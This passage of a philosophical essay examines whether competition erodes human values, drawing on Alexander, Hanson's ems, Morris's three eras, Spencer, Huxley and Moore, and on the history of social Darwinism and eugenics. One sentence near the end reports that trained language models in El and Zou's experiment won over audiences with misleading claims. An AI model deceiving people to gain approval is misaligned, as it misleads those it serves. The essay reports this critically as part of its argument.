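The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, objects that people who despair over Alexander's essay treat the world as if it were perfectly competitive. Perfect competition requires many buyers and sellers, identical products, complete knowledge of the market, no transport costs and free entry for new firms. Prices then fall to the cost of production, and a firm that spends anything on other goals goes bankrupt. Real markets are seldom like that. Zvi finds that most of Alexander's examples have turned out much better than the theory suggests, and he thinks such a long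 run of good results can't be luck. Poison doesn't keep getting into the coffee, most countries spend a reasonable share of their income on defence, and even people in Malthusian traps usually have a life outside work.

Zvi's examples show that the restraints work now, which Alexander accepts. They disagree about how long the restraints will last, but Zvi concedes that the ability to hold out so far won't be enough against artificial general intelligence or any other very powerful optimiser.

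A value can also disappear without perfect competition. In the example of the 99 eudaemonic agents, a one-percentage-point difference in growth was enough. The outcome depends on whether imperfect competition removes the rivals' advantage or only reduces it. If a weaver's customers will pay 10 per cent extra to avoid walking to the next town, he can keep his evenings free as long as doing so costs him less than that. But if weavers who work late can reinvest their profits in a shop next door, this protection is only temporary.

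A reply to Alexander on the blog Nintil argues that people can escape most of the traps if they are 95 per cent selfish instead of completely selfish. Alexander had imagined a country whose citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses or complains. Everyone hates the rules but expects everyone else to enforce them. The reply answers that someone would eventually complain at the family dinner table, that relatives would not kill him for it, and that the news would spread from one circle of friends to the next. People in real dilemmas also usually meet again, which gives them a reason to cooperate. Firms can also agree to stop fighting, as PayPal and its rival X.com did when they merged in 2000, partly because both feared a financial crash.

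The fish farms show that the goodwill needed to solve a shared problem depends heavily on the size of the group. Suppose that being 95 per cent selfish means valuing another owner's dollar at five cents. A filter saves each of the 1,000 owners $1, so it is worth 1 + 999 × 0.05, or about $51, to the owner who installs it. He won't pay $300 for it unless he values the others' dollars at about 30 cents. In a family of four, a similar problem would take much less goodwill to solve, because each person bears a quarter of the damage he causes. A little goodwill could still save the lake if the owners used it to enforce the pact. If each paid a dollar a month for an inspector with the power to fine offenders, nobody would gain by switching off his filter.

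The blogger adds that people, unlike evolution, can foresee trouble and act in time. This is true, but foresight can also speed up the loss. Bostrom points out that groups that expect to be outcompeted may cut back on the activities they value before any rival overtakes them.

### Whether winning has to crowd out everything else

Even fierce competition may preserve other things people value. What survives depends on whether competitors can make up for failing in one respect by succeeding in another. If a polished campaign can win an election for a candidate with no policies, competition will reduce the effort that candidates put into policy. But if some voters insist on sensible policies and others on a good speech, and a candidate needs both groups, competition preserves some of each. Better information can create such requirements. For example, once journalists can test coffee for pesticide,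 a plantation that sells contaminated coffee is likely to lose customers.

An economy of unconscious workers doesn't have to be a loss either. If engineers could build useful modules from copied minds without harming anyone, and conscious people owned them, the modules would be tools like today's machines. Bostrom's scenario is a disaster because the conscious owners disappear too.

However, competition can stop requiring something people value. For example, competitors would no longer need witty conversation if auditors could inspect their minds. A value that lasts only because a competition rewards it depends on that competition's rules, and competitors will look for easier ways to satisfy them.

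*Moloch and the Pareto optimal frontier* offers a way to reconcile the critics' good examples with Alexander's fears. The Pareto frontier here is the set of arrangements that people can't make more competitive without serving human values less well, or the reverse. Far from the frontier, people can improve both at once. For example, a better loom lets a household sell more cloth and still stop work at dusk. Close to the frontier, such improvements run out, and a household that wants to sell more has to give up its evenings. Competitiveness and the things people value could therefore rise together for centuries and then come into conflict.

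New inventions also move the frontier outwards, and the conflict may never come if they do so faster than competitors can use up the easy improvements. But competitors might reach the frontier, for example if a successful worker can be copied in an afternoon. They would then keep competing along it, where every gain requires giving up something that people value.

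## Whether past changes in values are a precedent

Someone can accept that competition will remove things people now care about and still not call this a loss. Things that people once cared about deeply have disappeared before, and hardly anyone today wants them back. The precedent argument turns this thought into a reason for accepting future changes:

1. Earlier people would have rejected many of the values we now hold.
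2. We do not regard the change from their values to ours as a loss.
3. The coming change is similar in kind.
4. Therefore we should not regard the coming change as a loss either.

Hanson supports the third premise in a passage that Caplan quotes at Econlib. He expects our descendants' habits and attitudes to differ from ours about as much as ours differ from our ancestors'. If he is right, an em who lives for her work may seem no more strange to us than a woman who votes and divorces would have seemed to a medieval peasant.

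### Morris's three eras

In 1982 the historian Ian Morris, then a student on an archaeological dig in Greece, saw an old man ride past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him under a heavy sack. Another student asked the man why she wasn't riding. He said she didn't have a donkey. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, Morris (2015) tries to explain both the man's answer and the students' surprise at it.

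He argues that the way a society gets its energy limits how it can organise itself, and that each form of organisation rewards different values. He divides the past 20,000 years into three broad eras and compares what people in each thought about hierarchy and violence.

| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers | Resented | Natural and right | Acceptable if the people choose them |
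| Unequal wealth | Wrong | Natural and right | Acceptable within limits |
| Men's power over women | Mild | Natural and right | Wrong |
| Violence | Often acceptable | Less acceptable | Rarely acceptable |

Foragers have to keep moving to find wild food, so they can't accumulate much, and anyone who is bullied can leave. A band as unequal as a royal court would not last long. Farmers stay in one place and need roads, ports and irrigation, and the societies that built these best usually did so by giving orders from the top. Rich landowners also needed many workers but often could not produce enough surplus to pay wages that would attract them. They could instead force people to work by threatening violence. Over time, people in such societies came to think this arrangement was right, and Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature.

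Morris explains the position of farmers' wives similarly. When people settled down, the average number of live births per woman rose from a little over four to nearly seven, and grain needed threshing and grinding before anyone could eat it. Most farming societies therefore kept women in and around the house. Industrial countries later gained from the opposite arrangement, because letting women take jobs could almost double their workforce.

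In episode *#134* of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Wiblin and Harris (2022) pressed Morris on how energy could change anyone's morals. He replied that it only determines what people gain or lose from their decisions. In his account, people who happen to choose what works in their circumstances prosper. Others either copy them, lose ground or are conquered, and eventually most people regard the successful way of living as the virtuous one. His slogan for this is "each age gets the thought it needs".

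Morris concludes that, if this is right, philosophers who look for one perfect system of values for every era are wasting their time. He declines to say that farmers were wrong and we are right. In the interview, he points out that almost every society accepted slavery for 5,000 years and asks whether all of them were mistaken. He suspects that he would hold roughly medieval values if he lived in the Middle Ages.

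He does not always maintain this neutrality. In the same interview he calls the philosophers John Stuart Mill and Jeremy Bentham "dead right" that nobody should force their version of the truth on others. By that principle, many medieval kings would have been wrong, regardless of what source of energy their subjects used.

### How strong his evidence is

Morris's best evidence is that farmers in distant parts of the world, with little or no contact, came to hold similar views about kings, slaves and wives. Foragers in distant places also shared a dislike of hierarchy. Similar circumstances can explain this agreement more easily than persuasion can. Differences among farmers also fit this explanation. In parts of Africa where land was plentiful, people farmed with hoes, which takes less upper-body strength than other methods, and women did nearly half the work in the fields.

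The evidence for the industrial era is weaker because industry began in one region and spread from there. Other countries may have come to resemble Britain because industry required it, or because they copied the richest country in the world. Morris himself says the correlations are very strong but that people can still argue about the cause.

Evidence about what most people thought is scarce for every era before the most recent one. Writing was expensive and few farmers could read, so the surviving record of "farming values" may mostly reflect the opinions of people who benefited from the hierarchy. The evidence on violence is also uncertain. Estimates that about a tenth of foragers died violently rest partly on damaged bones, and archaeologists disagree about how to interpret them. For example, a broken left forearm may have come from blocking an axe or from a fall.

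Morris's critics also point to what they consider major exceptions. Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, reports that the classicist Richard Seaford, who replies to Morris in the book, regards classical Athens as a challenge to the whole scheme. Athens lived mainly from farming but gave its male citizens an equal vote. Morris answers that trade brought such cities extra energy. Ranalli (2016), in *Fueling Value Change*, offers the simpler explanation that merchants do well where people can rise by their own efforts and the law holds officials to account. Ranalli also complains that Morris leaves out the herding peoples of Eurasia, who prized toughness and honour and conquered farmers from Egypt to China. Their descendants formed a ruling class with its own values, so a single farming society could contain two sets of values.

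Morris answers such criticism by saying that all scholarship simplifies, and that "what ideal types lose in reality, they make up for in clarity". This is good enough for the precedent argument, because its first premise requires only that many earlier people would have rejected our values, and no critic of the book denies that. Morris says that a normal Briton of 300 years ago would have been offended to learn that his wife would go out to work, that he could no longer own slaves and that Jews would own property.

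The criticism is stronger against the idea that each age gets what it needs. Morris calls slavery functionally necessary to farming societies. Ranalli answers that many of them managed without it, and that if an extra worker added little to the harvest, landowners should have wanted fewer workers. He thinks slavery existed because some people had the power to impose it. The blogger Peter (2015), in a review also titled *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, compares the idea to claiming that farmers needed the malnutrition that came with farming. A practice can spread and last for thousands of years even if it makes most people worse off.

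### Which of the changes competition drove

Hanson agrees with Morris about the first two eras but not the third. In Overcoming Bias' *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*, he argues that selection had enough time and was strong enough to shape forager and farmer values. Foragers lived for many thousands of generations and farmers for a few hundred. Both were so poor that a small advantage could let one group replace another, and historians can trace successive farming cultures that fell to war or famine. The spread of farming itself seems to have involved much replacement. According to Morris, only 10 to 20 per cent of the DNA of people in Britain today comes from the population that lived there before farming.

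Industry has existed for fewer than a dozen generations. Most people in rich countries have enough to eat whatever they believe, and Hanson thinks modern wars have been too small and too rare to select strongly among cultures. He accepts that competition has shaped how firms organise work, because firms fail often and copy each other. But Morris wants to explain larger commitments, such as support for democracy and gender equality. Hanson reads the long-running World Values Survey as evidence that these spread mainly because people changed their values, rather than because successful nations or individuals replaced others. He thinks people changed largely because they grew richer.

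He gives more of the evidence in a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015). National values differ along two main dimensions, and one of them correlates strongly with average wealth. Richer countries score higher on it, a country's score rises as it grows richer, and an unusual jump in wealth comes with an unusual jump in score.

Hanson argues, in posts reprinted in *Our Past*, that money has this effect because farming required people to behave in ways that felt unnatural to them. They had to work long hours at dull tasks, obey their betters, stay faithful to one spouse and remain in one village. In his account, they complied out of fear, because a poor farmer whose neighbours shunned him might starve, and his priest told him that an angry god was watching. As people grew richer they had less to fear, so they drifted back towards forager habits, which came more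 easily to them. They kept farmer-like discipline mainly in schools and workplaces, where it helps to produce wealth.

Vaisey and Kiley's surveys suggest that adults mostly keep the attitudes they had when they were young, so the change may have come from children who grew up richer than their parents rather than from adults changing their minds. That still would not be displacement. Akaliyski and colleagues found that population growth held back average support for gender equality, but that support spread anyway.

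But competition can also change values without replacing anyone, through imitation or pressure, and Morris relies on effects of this kind. Wiblin suggested that evolutionary pressure is weaker in the modern world, because nobody would invade an Australia that barred women from work. Morris disagreed because he thinks people still see what they lose through their choices and adjust. In nineteenth-century Britain, he says, people noticed that a broader electorate made the country richer, so they widened it further.

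The correlation between wealth and egalitarian values can't settle this, because it would appear whether wealth made people more egalitarian or egalitarian countries became wealthier. A country that struck oil would be a better test. Its people would become rich without needing the talents of women or the poor, so if they became more egalitarian anyway, wealth itself would be the more likely cause.

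Wiblin proposed another explanation, that fossil fuels gave people the time to argue about right and wrong and the money to act on their conclusions. Morris replied that there is a very good chance this is correct, and that it fits his theory because energy would still be the ultimate cause.

The precedent argument depends on which of these explanations is right. Its second premise is most plausible for the changes of the past 300 years, such as the end of legal slavery and the growing acceptance that race has no bearing on a person's rights. *The Limits of Evolutionary Explanation* quotes a description of the principle of racial equality as having "near universal endorsement" in the United States, even though prejudice persists. If Hanson is right about the cause, people approve most readily of a change that competition did little to drive.

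The transition to farming is a much better example of value change under harsh competition, and few people approve of it as a whole. It brought kings whom their subjects worshipped, slavery on a vast scale and the subjection of wives. It also seems to have made people less tolerant of violence, which counts in its favour but would not do much to reassure a forager. Morris attributes this lower tolerance to rulers who wanted their subjects to pay taxes instead of killing each other.

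Hanson expects the em economy, with its subsistence wages and rapid copying, to resemble the farming era by bringing selection back and reversing the changes that wealth caused. He suggests that ems might find farmer-style self-sacrifice useful, and that religious ems might accept deletion more calmly when a more efficient version of them became available. On his account, the closest precedent for the em economy is therefore the transition to farming, which most modern readers would want to repeat less than any other.

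### How much people have really changed

Caplan also disputes the precedent, because he thinks Hanson exaggerates how different our ancestors were. He finds Shakespeare's characters more credible than those of modern fiction, and Roman historians make more sense to him than modern ones. He quotes the Roman playwright Terence, who wrote that he considered nothing human alien to him.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because later generations chose which plays to keep performing and probably preferred those with characters they could recognise. A reader can also understand someone without sharing his values. Modern audiences understand why Petruchio starves his wife into obedience in *The Taming of the Shrew*, but many of them still find the play hard to enjoy.

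Even so, Caplan has a point that some underlying values persist across eras. Ranalli notes that Morris chose to study hierarchy and violence, where the eras differ most. If Morris had studied security and autonomy, he would have found people in every era who wanted both. A farmer who submitted to a lord gave up some autonomy for protection from raiders, and a citizen of a modern state can have more of each. Morris partly anticipates this objection, since he invites critics to test his theory on other values.

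Some of the remaining difference comes from beliefs. Foragers thought fairness meant treating everyone alike, while farmers thought it meant treating different people differently. An Egyptian who believed that Pharaoh was a god had a good reason to treat him differently. If the Egyptian had lost that belief, he might have stopped bowing without coming to care about anything new.

Hanson's explanation of the industrial era also implies much continuity. He describes human values as conditional on wealth, so the same disposition produces different attitudes in poor and rich people. A weaver might praise hard work when her children are hungry and leisure when they are fed, changing her attitude whenever her fortunes change. But if families like hers go bankrupt and only those who would praise hard work at any income remain, good years will no longer revive the praise of leisure.

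This weakens the third premise. If industry mostly changed people's circumstances, while an em economy would also select among their dispositions, then accepting the changes industry brought gives us little reason to accept those an em economy would bring. The changes may also differ in scale. Morris expects the next hundred years to change the human condition more than the previous hundred thousand did, so on his own view the past is a poor guide.

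### Values people hold and values that are valid

In *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self*, another of the replies in Morris's book, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2015) distinguishes the values a society holds from the values people ought to hold. Anthropologists can discover the first by observation, but explaining how a society's members came to hold their values does not settle whether they are right to hold them. Morris rejects the distinction. He thinks there are only the basic values that biology gave human beings and the forms these take in different societies.

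The precedent argument has a problem whichever of them is right. If Korsgaard is right that some values are valid, then abolishing slavery was no loss because slavery was wrong, and a future society that brought it back would be doing wrong again. So a past improvement doesn't support a later change that reverses it.

If Morris is right, saying that abolition was no loss means only that it was no loss by the standards of people like us. By those standards, the return of slavery would be a loss. Our descendants might disagree, as slave owners would have disagreed with us, but Morris's theory gives us no reason to adopt our descendants' standards in advance.

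The argument seems persuasive partly because it changes the point of view. Its second premise is about how people view a past change that produced them, while its conclusion is about how people should view a future change that will replace them. We are to our descendants as the Briton of 1720 was to us. The precedent gives us reason to expect that we will object to the change and our descendants won't mind it, but it isn't evidence of who will be right.

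### Approval after the fact

People are poor judges of a change that made them who they are. In *The View from Here* (2013), the philosopher R. Jay Wallace discusses a girl who decides to have a baby while too young to give it a good start in life. She later loves the child and cannot wish it had never been born, so she cannot wholeheartedly regret her decision. The decision was still a bad one, because she had good reasons to wait, and the love that now stops her from regretting it did not exist when she made it.

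Wallace extends the point to history. Many people's lives and projects depend on past injustice, and someone who is glad of her own life may be committed to being glad of what made it possible. Britons descended mostly from the farmers who largely replaced the earlier foragers are in this position, but their attachment to their own lives does not show that the foragers lost nothing.

A numerical example shows how little such approval can tell us. Suppose a visitor thinks it equally likely that the weavers' town changed for better or for worse. She also knows that townspeople approve of changes for the better 98 times in 100 and of changes for the worse 95 times in 100, because in both cases they grew up with the result. When she hears that the weavers approve, the probability that the change was good becomes

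0.98/(0.98 + 0.95) ≈ 0.51

She has learned almost nothing, because if those who closed early had won, their descendants would have told her just as sincerely that they were glad to have their evenings.

Approval would be better evidence if it came from people who knew both ways of life and were committed to neither. A weaver who had spent ten years in an early-closing town and ten in a late one could tell the visitor much more, especially if she had been free to choose where to stay. It also matters who is asked. Ranalli accuses Morris of confusing the kind of society that wins with the kind a person would want to belong to. Ancient Rome lasted for centuries, but that did not help its slaves. Someone who had to join an ancient farming society without knowing her place in it might well choose the Essenes, an egalitarian Jewish sect, over Rome.

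### Many small steps

Even if each generation were right to accept the next, nobody would have to accept the final result. Suppose the people of a town care about ten things. Each generation stops caring about one of the original ten and starts caring about something new, and everyone approves of any generation that shares at least eight of their own ten values. Parents approve of their children and grandchildren, but not of their great-grandchildren, who share only seven. After ten generations, none of the original values remain, even though all the parents approved of their own children.

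The precedent argument can be repeated without limit. If people accept the next change because they accept the last one, their successors can use the same reasoning for the change after that. Eventually the argument would justify Bostrom's economy of unconscious modules, provided the world got there gradually. By then nobody would be left to look back and approve, so the analogy with our own view of the past would have stopped holding at some earlier point, and the argument doesn't show where.

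A supporter could reply that each generation is the best judge of its own life, and that the tenth is no worse off for having forgotten the first. That may be true, but the reply makes the successors' satisfaction the standard. It would be equally good if values had never changed before, so it doesn't rely on the precedent.

### What remains of the argument

The second premise also depends on which past changes people consider. Defenders tend to mention abolition and votes for women, but seldom the thousands of years in which farmers learned to revere kings, or the Europeans who shipped Africans across the Atlantic as slaves and found ways to justify it. With those changes included, the record is mixed, and some losses lasted a very long time before anyone reversed them.

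Past changes in values give us good reason to distrust our disgust at future ones. The Briton of 1720 was sure that a world of working wives would be a disaster, but his certainty was very weak evidence that it would be. If our only objection to a future society is that its values shock us, our objection is no stronger than his.

The Briton's objections failed because he wrongly thought women unfit for most work and gave little weight to what women or slaves wanted for themselves. An objection to a future society deserves less confidence if it contains similar mistakes, for example if people recoil from ems only because they assume that a mind in a computer must be miserable. The objection that a world without conscious beings would benefit nobody doesn't obviously depend on such a mistake, but it may contain one that we haven't noticed, since the Briton didn't notice his either.

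Morris raises a harder case. He thinks nobody knows whether democracies will make the best use of artificial intelligence and new sources of energy, and that authoritarian governments may do better. If they do, he would expect other countries to copy them and people to come to believe that obedience is right. Their grandchildren might then regard elections much as we regard the divine right of kings. A democrat today can predict this and still call it a loss, as long as he has better grounds than the Briton had. He might argue, for instance, that people who cannot remove their rulers have little protection when those rulers ignore what they want. That objection would still hold even if the grandchildren were content, and even though values have changed before.

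## Whether winning a competition shows that values are better

If authoritarian countries overtook the democracies, some people would say this proved that obedience was the better value. They might mean that being better is just being fitter, so the democracies' defeat would settle the question. They might mean that winning is evidence that a value is better, because values that serve people well tend to win. Or they might mean only that people who want democracy to last should pay attention to what wins. These claims need different arguments, and someone can accept the last while rejecting the other two.

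### Spencer on good and evolved conduct

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer came close to making evolution the measure of goodness in *The Data of Ethics* (1879). In the chapter *Good and Bad Conduct*, he argues that people call a thing good when it suits its purpose, as a knife does when it cuts well, and that they judge conduct the same way. They call an act good if it helps someone stay alive, raise children or let others live full lives, and they call conduct best when it does all three.

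Spencer argued that evolution leads creatures to live longer and fuller lives, to rear their young more successfully and, once they live in societies, to help each other more. He concluded that the conduct people call good is "the relatively more evolved conduct".

Spencer then points out that this assumes life is worth living. A pessimist who thinks life brings more pain than pleasure would condemn whatever prolongs it, while an optimist would praise it. Both judge life by its balance of pleasure and pain, so Spencer makes that balance the final test. He asks whether anyone would still count theft as a crime if having his pocket picked filled the victim with joy by brightening his prospects.

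One argument links pleasure to evolution through survival. Creatures repeat what they enjoy and avoid what hurts. A species that enjoyed harmful things would keep doing them and die out, so the surviving creatures must, on average, enjoy what keeps them alive. If so, evolved conduct should also tend to be pleasant.

The link between pleasure and survival is loose even on Spencer's account. He admits that drunkards and gamblers enjoy what harms them, which he attributes to people's incomplete adaptation to civilised life. A well-fed species can also have many pleasures that don't help it survive, such as the weavers' singing. The argument applies only to creatures that feel, so it gives no reason to expect that the winners of a future competition will feel anything.

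Spencer's view therefore supports the winners of a competition less than his reputation suggests. When a household ruins its neighbours by weaving at night, its conduct is not the most evolved kind, because it does not help them to live full lives. Since Spencer judges life by its pleasure, he would also have to say that Bostrom's economy of unconscious modules contained nothing good, however well it competed.

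### Huxley and Moore

In his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, the biologist T. H. Huxley blamed part of the confusion on the word "fittest". It sounds like "best", but which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. In an 1890 letter quoted in *Jungle versus Garden*, he complained that the phrase "survival of the fittest" had done much harm, because selection can also lead to degradation, as it has in some parasites.

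Huxley accepted that moral feelings had probably evolved, but he argued that immoral feelings had evolved too, so the thief follows nature just as much as the philanthropist. He concluded that a society makes moral progress by combating the natural struggle for existence, and that its laws should aim at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive".

Huxley went too far when he described virtue as the opposite, in all respects, of what brings success in the struggle for existence. Restraint and mutual help can make a group stronger, and Darwin wrote that selfish and quarrelsome people will not hold together. But Huxley's argument doesn't require virtue and success to conflict all the time. If one occurs without the other even occasionally, virtue can't simply consist in success.

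G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher, raised the same problem in *Principia Ethica* (1903). In the chapter *Naturalistic Ethics*, he writes that the survival of the fittest means only the survival of the "fittest to survive". Spencer claimed to have proved that conduct gains "ethical sanction" as it becomes more peaceful and cooperative. Moore replied that Spencer had tried to prove only that such conduct is more evolved, not that being more evolved makes it better. Moore used the term "naturalistic fallacy" for treating goodness as the same thing as a natural property, such as being pleasant or more evolved. He added that evolution has led upwards, if it has, only because conditions happened to be favourable, and that under other conditions the same laws could bring about human extinction.

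Moore saw that Spencer mostly judged conduct by pleasure, but he objected to this part of Spencer's view too. Spencer thought that more evolved conduct was better if it produced more life and if life contained more pleasure than pain. Suppose one policy leads to 100 people with ten units of pleasure each, and another to 1,000 people with half a unit each. The larger population contains more life, and that life is still worth living, so Spencer's two conditions favour it. But its total pleasure is 500 units instead of 1,000, so someone who cared only about pleasure would choose the smaller population. Moore suspected that Spencer still valued the quantity of life for its own sake. An economy that copied minds until their lives were barely worth living could also meet Spencer's two conditions.

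Weinstein (2024) thinks Moore was wrong to accuse Spencer of the naturalistic fallacy. Moore himself hedged the accusation because he found Spencer's language too loose to attribute a definite view to him.

### What the open question shows

In his best-known argument, from the book's first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore tests any proposed definition of "good" by asking whether the thing it describes is good. If "good" meant "more evolved", asking whether more evolved conduct is good would amount to asking whether more evolved conduct is more evolved. But people can understand the first question and doubt that the answer is yes, so Moore infers that the two expressions stand for different ideas.

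This prevents anyone from proving that the late weavers are better by defining "better" as winning. But words with different meanings can still refer to the same thing. In 1750 a chemist could sensibly have asked whether water was made of two gases, and the answer would have been yes. Moore himself allows that the things we desire to desire may always be good, even though "good" doesn't mean "what we desire to desire". His argument therefore doesn't refute someone who claims, as a discovery about value rather than a definition, that whatever survives is good.

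The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* reports another objection, that any successful definition will seem uninformative. But if a correct definition can tell people something they hadn't noticed, they may doubt it at first, and their doubt would not show that it was wrong.

Hanson says in *Neo Social Darwinism* that Moore's charge of a naturalistic fallacy counts no more against evolutionary ethics than against any other concrete claim about where moral value lies. This is right, since people can ask whether pleasure is good just as they can ask whether survival is. But answering Moore's objection does not give a reason to believe evolutionary ethics.

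The claim that goodness consists in fitness also has implausible implications. It implies that lichens would become better than oaks if the climate cooled. It also implies that free evenings are bad in a town where workshops may stay open all night, but stop being bad once the council makes the workshops close at dusk, even though the evenings are the same and only the rules of the competition have changed.

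### The label and what people used the arguments for

Spencer, now widely known as the leading "social Darwinist", did not think that natural selection adequately explained how species evolve. Hodgson (2004), in *Social Darwinism in Anglophone Academic Journals*, found the term in only nine of more than 42,000 journal articles and reviews from before the First World War. Those who used it mostly disapproved of what they were describing, and no school of thought used the name for itself. The term became common after 1944, when the historian Richard Hofstadter published a book on the subject during the war against Nazism. O'Connell and Ruse, in *Social Darwinism*, found an earlier first use than Hodgson did, in an 1877 discussion of Irish landholding, but they agree that people came to use it as a name for their opponents.

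People drew conflicting political conclusions from the theory of evolution. The Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin pointed to mutual aid among animals and argued that people should cooperate. The British economist Walter Bagehot applied Darwin's ideas to society and defended liberal democracy. William Graham Sumner, a professor at Yale, occasionally borrowed Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" to excuse inequality and market competition.

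Opponents chose the label, but that does not excuse the arguments. Scientists and politicians used them to claim that white people were a higher race and that their conquests proved it. Hodgson gives the example of Joseph Le Conte, who headed the American Association for the Advancement of Science and in 1892 published a book that called black people an inferior and doomed race. Moore described how people had inferred from evolution that Europeans were superior to Native Americans, and summed up their evidence as "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us."

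Others used such arguments to justify forced sterilisation. They said that charity and medicine now kept alive people whom nature would once have removed, and that the state should stop these "unfit" people from having children. Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907. American states eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of them poor, disabled or confined to institutions, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000. Hodgson notes that eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling marriage and reproduction, had supporters among conservatives, liberals and socialists.

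The case for sterilisation did not follow from Darwin's theory. Its supporters complained that the "unfit" had too many children, but under that theory people who leave more descendants are fitter. Eugenicists had already decided which people were worth more, and they used the word "fit" to make their ranking sound like biology.

### When success is evidence

Someone can treat fitness as a sign of goodness without thinking that goodness consists in fitness. Moore saw no fallacy in this, but he insisted that we would first have to work out what is good, and he doubted that we would need to appeal to evolution after that.

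Survival does not even reliably show fitness. Bagg (2017), in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, explains that some traits persist only by chance, and that biologists resort to this explanation when they can find no advantage. Other traits helped in the past, and selection has not yet removed them. A custom may therefore be very old without helping the people who keep it, or even helping itself spread.

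Being fitter does not make an agent's values better. Bostrom imagines a plague that kills all mammals to counter the feeling that if fitter agents displace us, they must deserve the world's resources more. The germs would have proved fitter, but their victory would not be a good thing. The plague wins because it copies itself quickly in bodies that cannot stop it, and it can do this without benefiting anyone. If a mind wins mainly because its owner can copy it cheaply, its victory gives us no better reason to admire its values.

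Success is stronger evidence of better values when people win because of something worth having. Suppose the people in one of two villages beside a marsh trust each other enough to share the work of draining it, so fewer of their children die of fever and the village grows. Anyone who knows why it grew has evidence that trust did the villagers some good. People's willingness to adopt a way of life can also be evidence. If weavers from the late-working town spend a year in an early-closing one, and most of them choose to stay although they earn less, then free evenings are probably worth more to them than the lost wages.

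But willing adopters can still make things worse. Each owner on Alexander's lake willingly switches off his filter, because he keeps the savings while his neighbours bear most of the damage. The trained language models in El and Zou's experiment won over some of their audience with misleading claims. Willing adoption is therefore good evidence that values are better only if the adopters know what they are getting and bear most of any harm themselves.

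When people win through force or exploitation, their success is almost no evidence that their values are better. Suppose a farmer employs ten free workers who each produce goods worth 10 and receive wages of 8. He keeps 20. A neighbour has ten slaves who each produce only 9, because they work unwillingly, but he spends 3 on feeding and guarding each of them. He keeps 60. If both spend what they keep on more land and workers, the slave owner's estate can expand three times as fast. It produces less and its workers are far worse off, but he keeps more because he gives them less.

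Competitive success is a test of a moral view only where acting badly also makes people compete badly, as when a king who executes the bearers of bad news stops hearing any. Societies that understand physics build better bridges and tend to prosper, and someone who believes in moral truths might expect the same of societies that understand morality. The cases differ because a bridge built on false physics may fall down whatever its builders believe, while a slave owner's estate grows partly because he acts on his mistaken view of slavery. A practice that lasts under many different conditions has passed more tests, but slavery lasted for thousands of years under very different rulers and religions.

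The victory of the weavers who worked late shows that they could sell cloth more cheaply, which did benefit their customers. But it is almost no evidence of the value of a free evening, because no customer was paying for one.

### Selection as a guide to means

The most modest claim is that people who want their values to last have to consider fitness. Moore accepted that the theory of evolution might help people learn what they can achieve and how, though he thought writers on ethics rarely gave it such a humble role.

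Hanson's "Neo Social Darwinism" uses natural selection as a guide to achieving long-term aims. Suppose a weaver wants people to be singing in her town two hundred years from now. She has to leave behind something that leads people to sing and that either lasts that long or gives rise to other things that do. She could raise children who love music, found a choir school or start a festival. Hanson argues that she should use natural selection to choose, because it is our main account of which things last and what they lead to. A choir school that also teaches a trade might keep its pupils in hard times, while one that teaches only singing might have to close. He adds that the people most likely to share her aims later are people like her, so helping such people multiply will often be a good strategy.

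Hanson anticipates the worry that this would lead back to war and genocide. He answers that the analysis would not obviously favor them, because victims may retaliate or might have made useful allies, and because a culture can benefit from keeping its moral principles even when breaking them looks profitable. But he says he cannot guarantee that the analysis will never favor war or genocide. A person who values not forcing others already has a reason to refuse, whatever the result of the analysis. Hanson replies that people may not always obey their principles, and that cultural evolution may long outlive them. Both may be true, but neither is a reason to give up the principles.

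Predicting that something will win does not by itself give anyone a reason to want it to win. A doctor who predicts an epidemic has a reason to prepare a vaccine, and a democrat who expects authoritarian states to do well has a reason to look for ways to make democracy more competitive. Hanson can accept this, since his argument lets people start from almost any aim. But he ends by recommending that people study how to "participate in and promote" the Darwinian struggle, and his argument supports only participating. The weaver might do most for singing by persuading the council to close workshops at dusk, which would weaken the struggle that threatens singing. Hanson also reports that only 10 per cent of his followers in an online poll favoured policies that resist Darwinian outcomes, but their preferences don't show that they are right.

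The modest claim is a useful correction to Huxley, though. A town that restrains competition among its own people may still lose its trade to a town that doesn't. Anyone who wants to combat the struggle has to find a way to do so that can survive competition.

The advice also depends on the accuracy of the forecast behind it. Hanson offers *The Age of Em* as evidence that useful prediction of the distant future is possible. The book works out one such future in great detail, but nobody can check whether he got it right because no em economy exists yet. If the weaver is unsure which institutions will last, she would do better to support several than to support only a single choir school.

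### Whether fitness would come to seem an end

Hanson predicts that for people who adopt his approach, "evolving well will seem a lot like an ultimate end". Survival will matter to nearly all of their long-term plans, and he thinks people are bad at distinguishing very useful means from things they want for their own sake.

Money sometimes has this effect. Spencer describes a miser who begins by wanting money for what it can buy and ends by wanting only the money. But Spencer adds that the miser, if asked to justify himself, has to fall back on what money can buy. We can ask the weaver a similar question. Would she rather have 10,000 descendants who don't sing or 50 who all do? She will choose the 50 if she only ever wanted descendants to keep the singing going. Choosing the 10,000 would mean that she now cares more about fitness than about singing.

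Hardly anyone faces such a stark choice. In ordinary times, a musical family with more children also produces more singers, so the weaver may never find out whether she cares about her family's growth or its music, and she can confuse the two with little consequence. That confusion matters a great deal under harsh competition, because her family may be able to grow only by giving up music.

Selection could also make Hanson's prediction come true without anyone confusing means with ends. Suppose some families want descendants so that there will be singers, while others want descendants for their own sake. In a bad year, the musical families keep paying for lessons, and the others spend the money on raising another child. After enough bad years, nearly everyone in the town will come from the second kind of family. Hardly any of them will sing, and they will think it obvious that fitness is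 valuable in itself.

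## Whether the evolved origin of present values weakens objections to later ones

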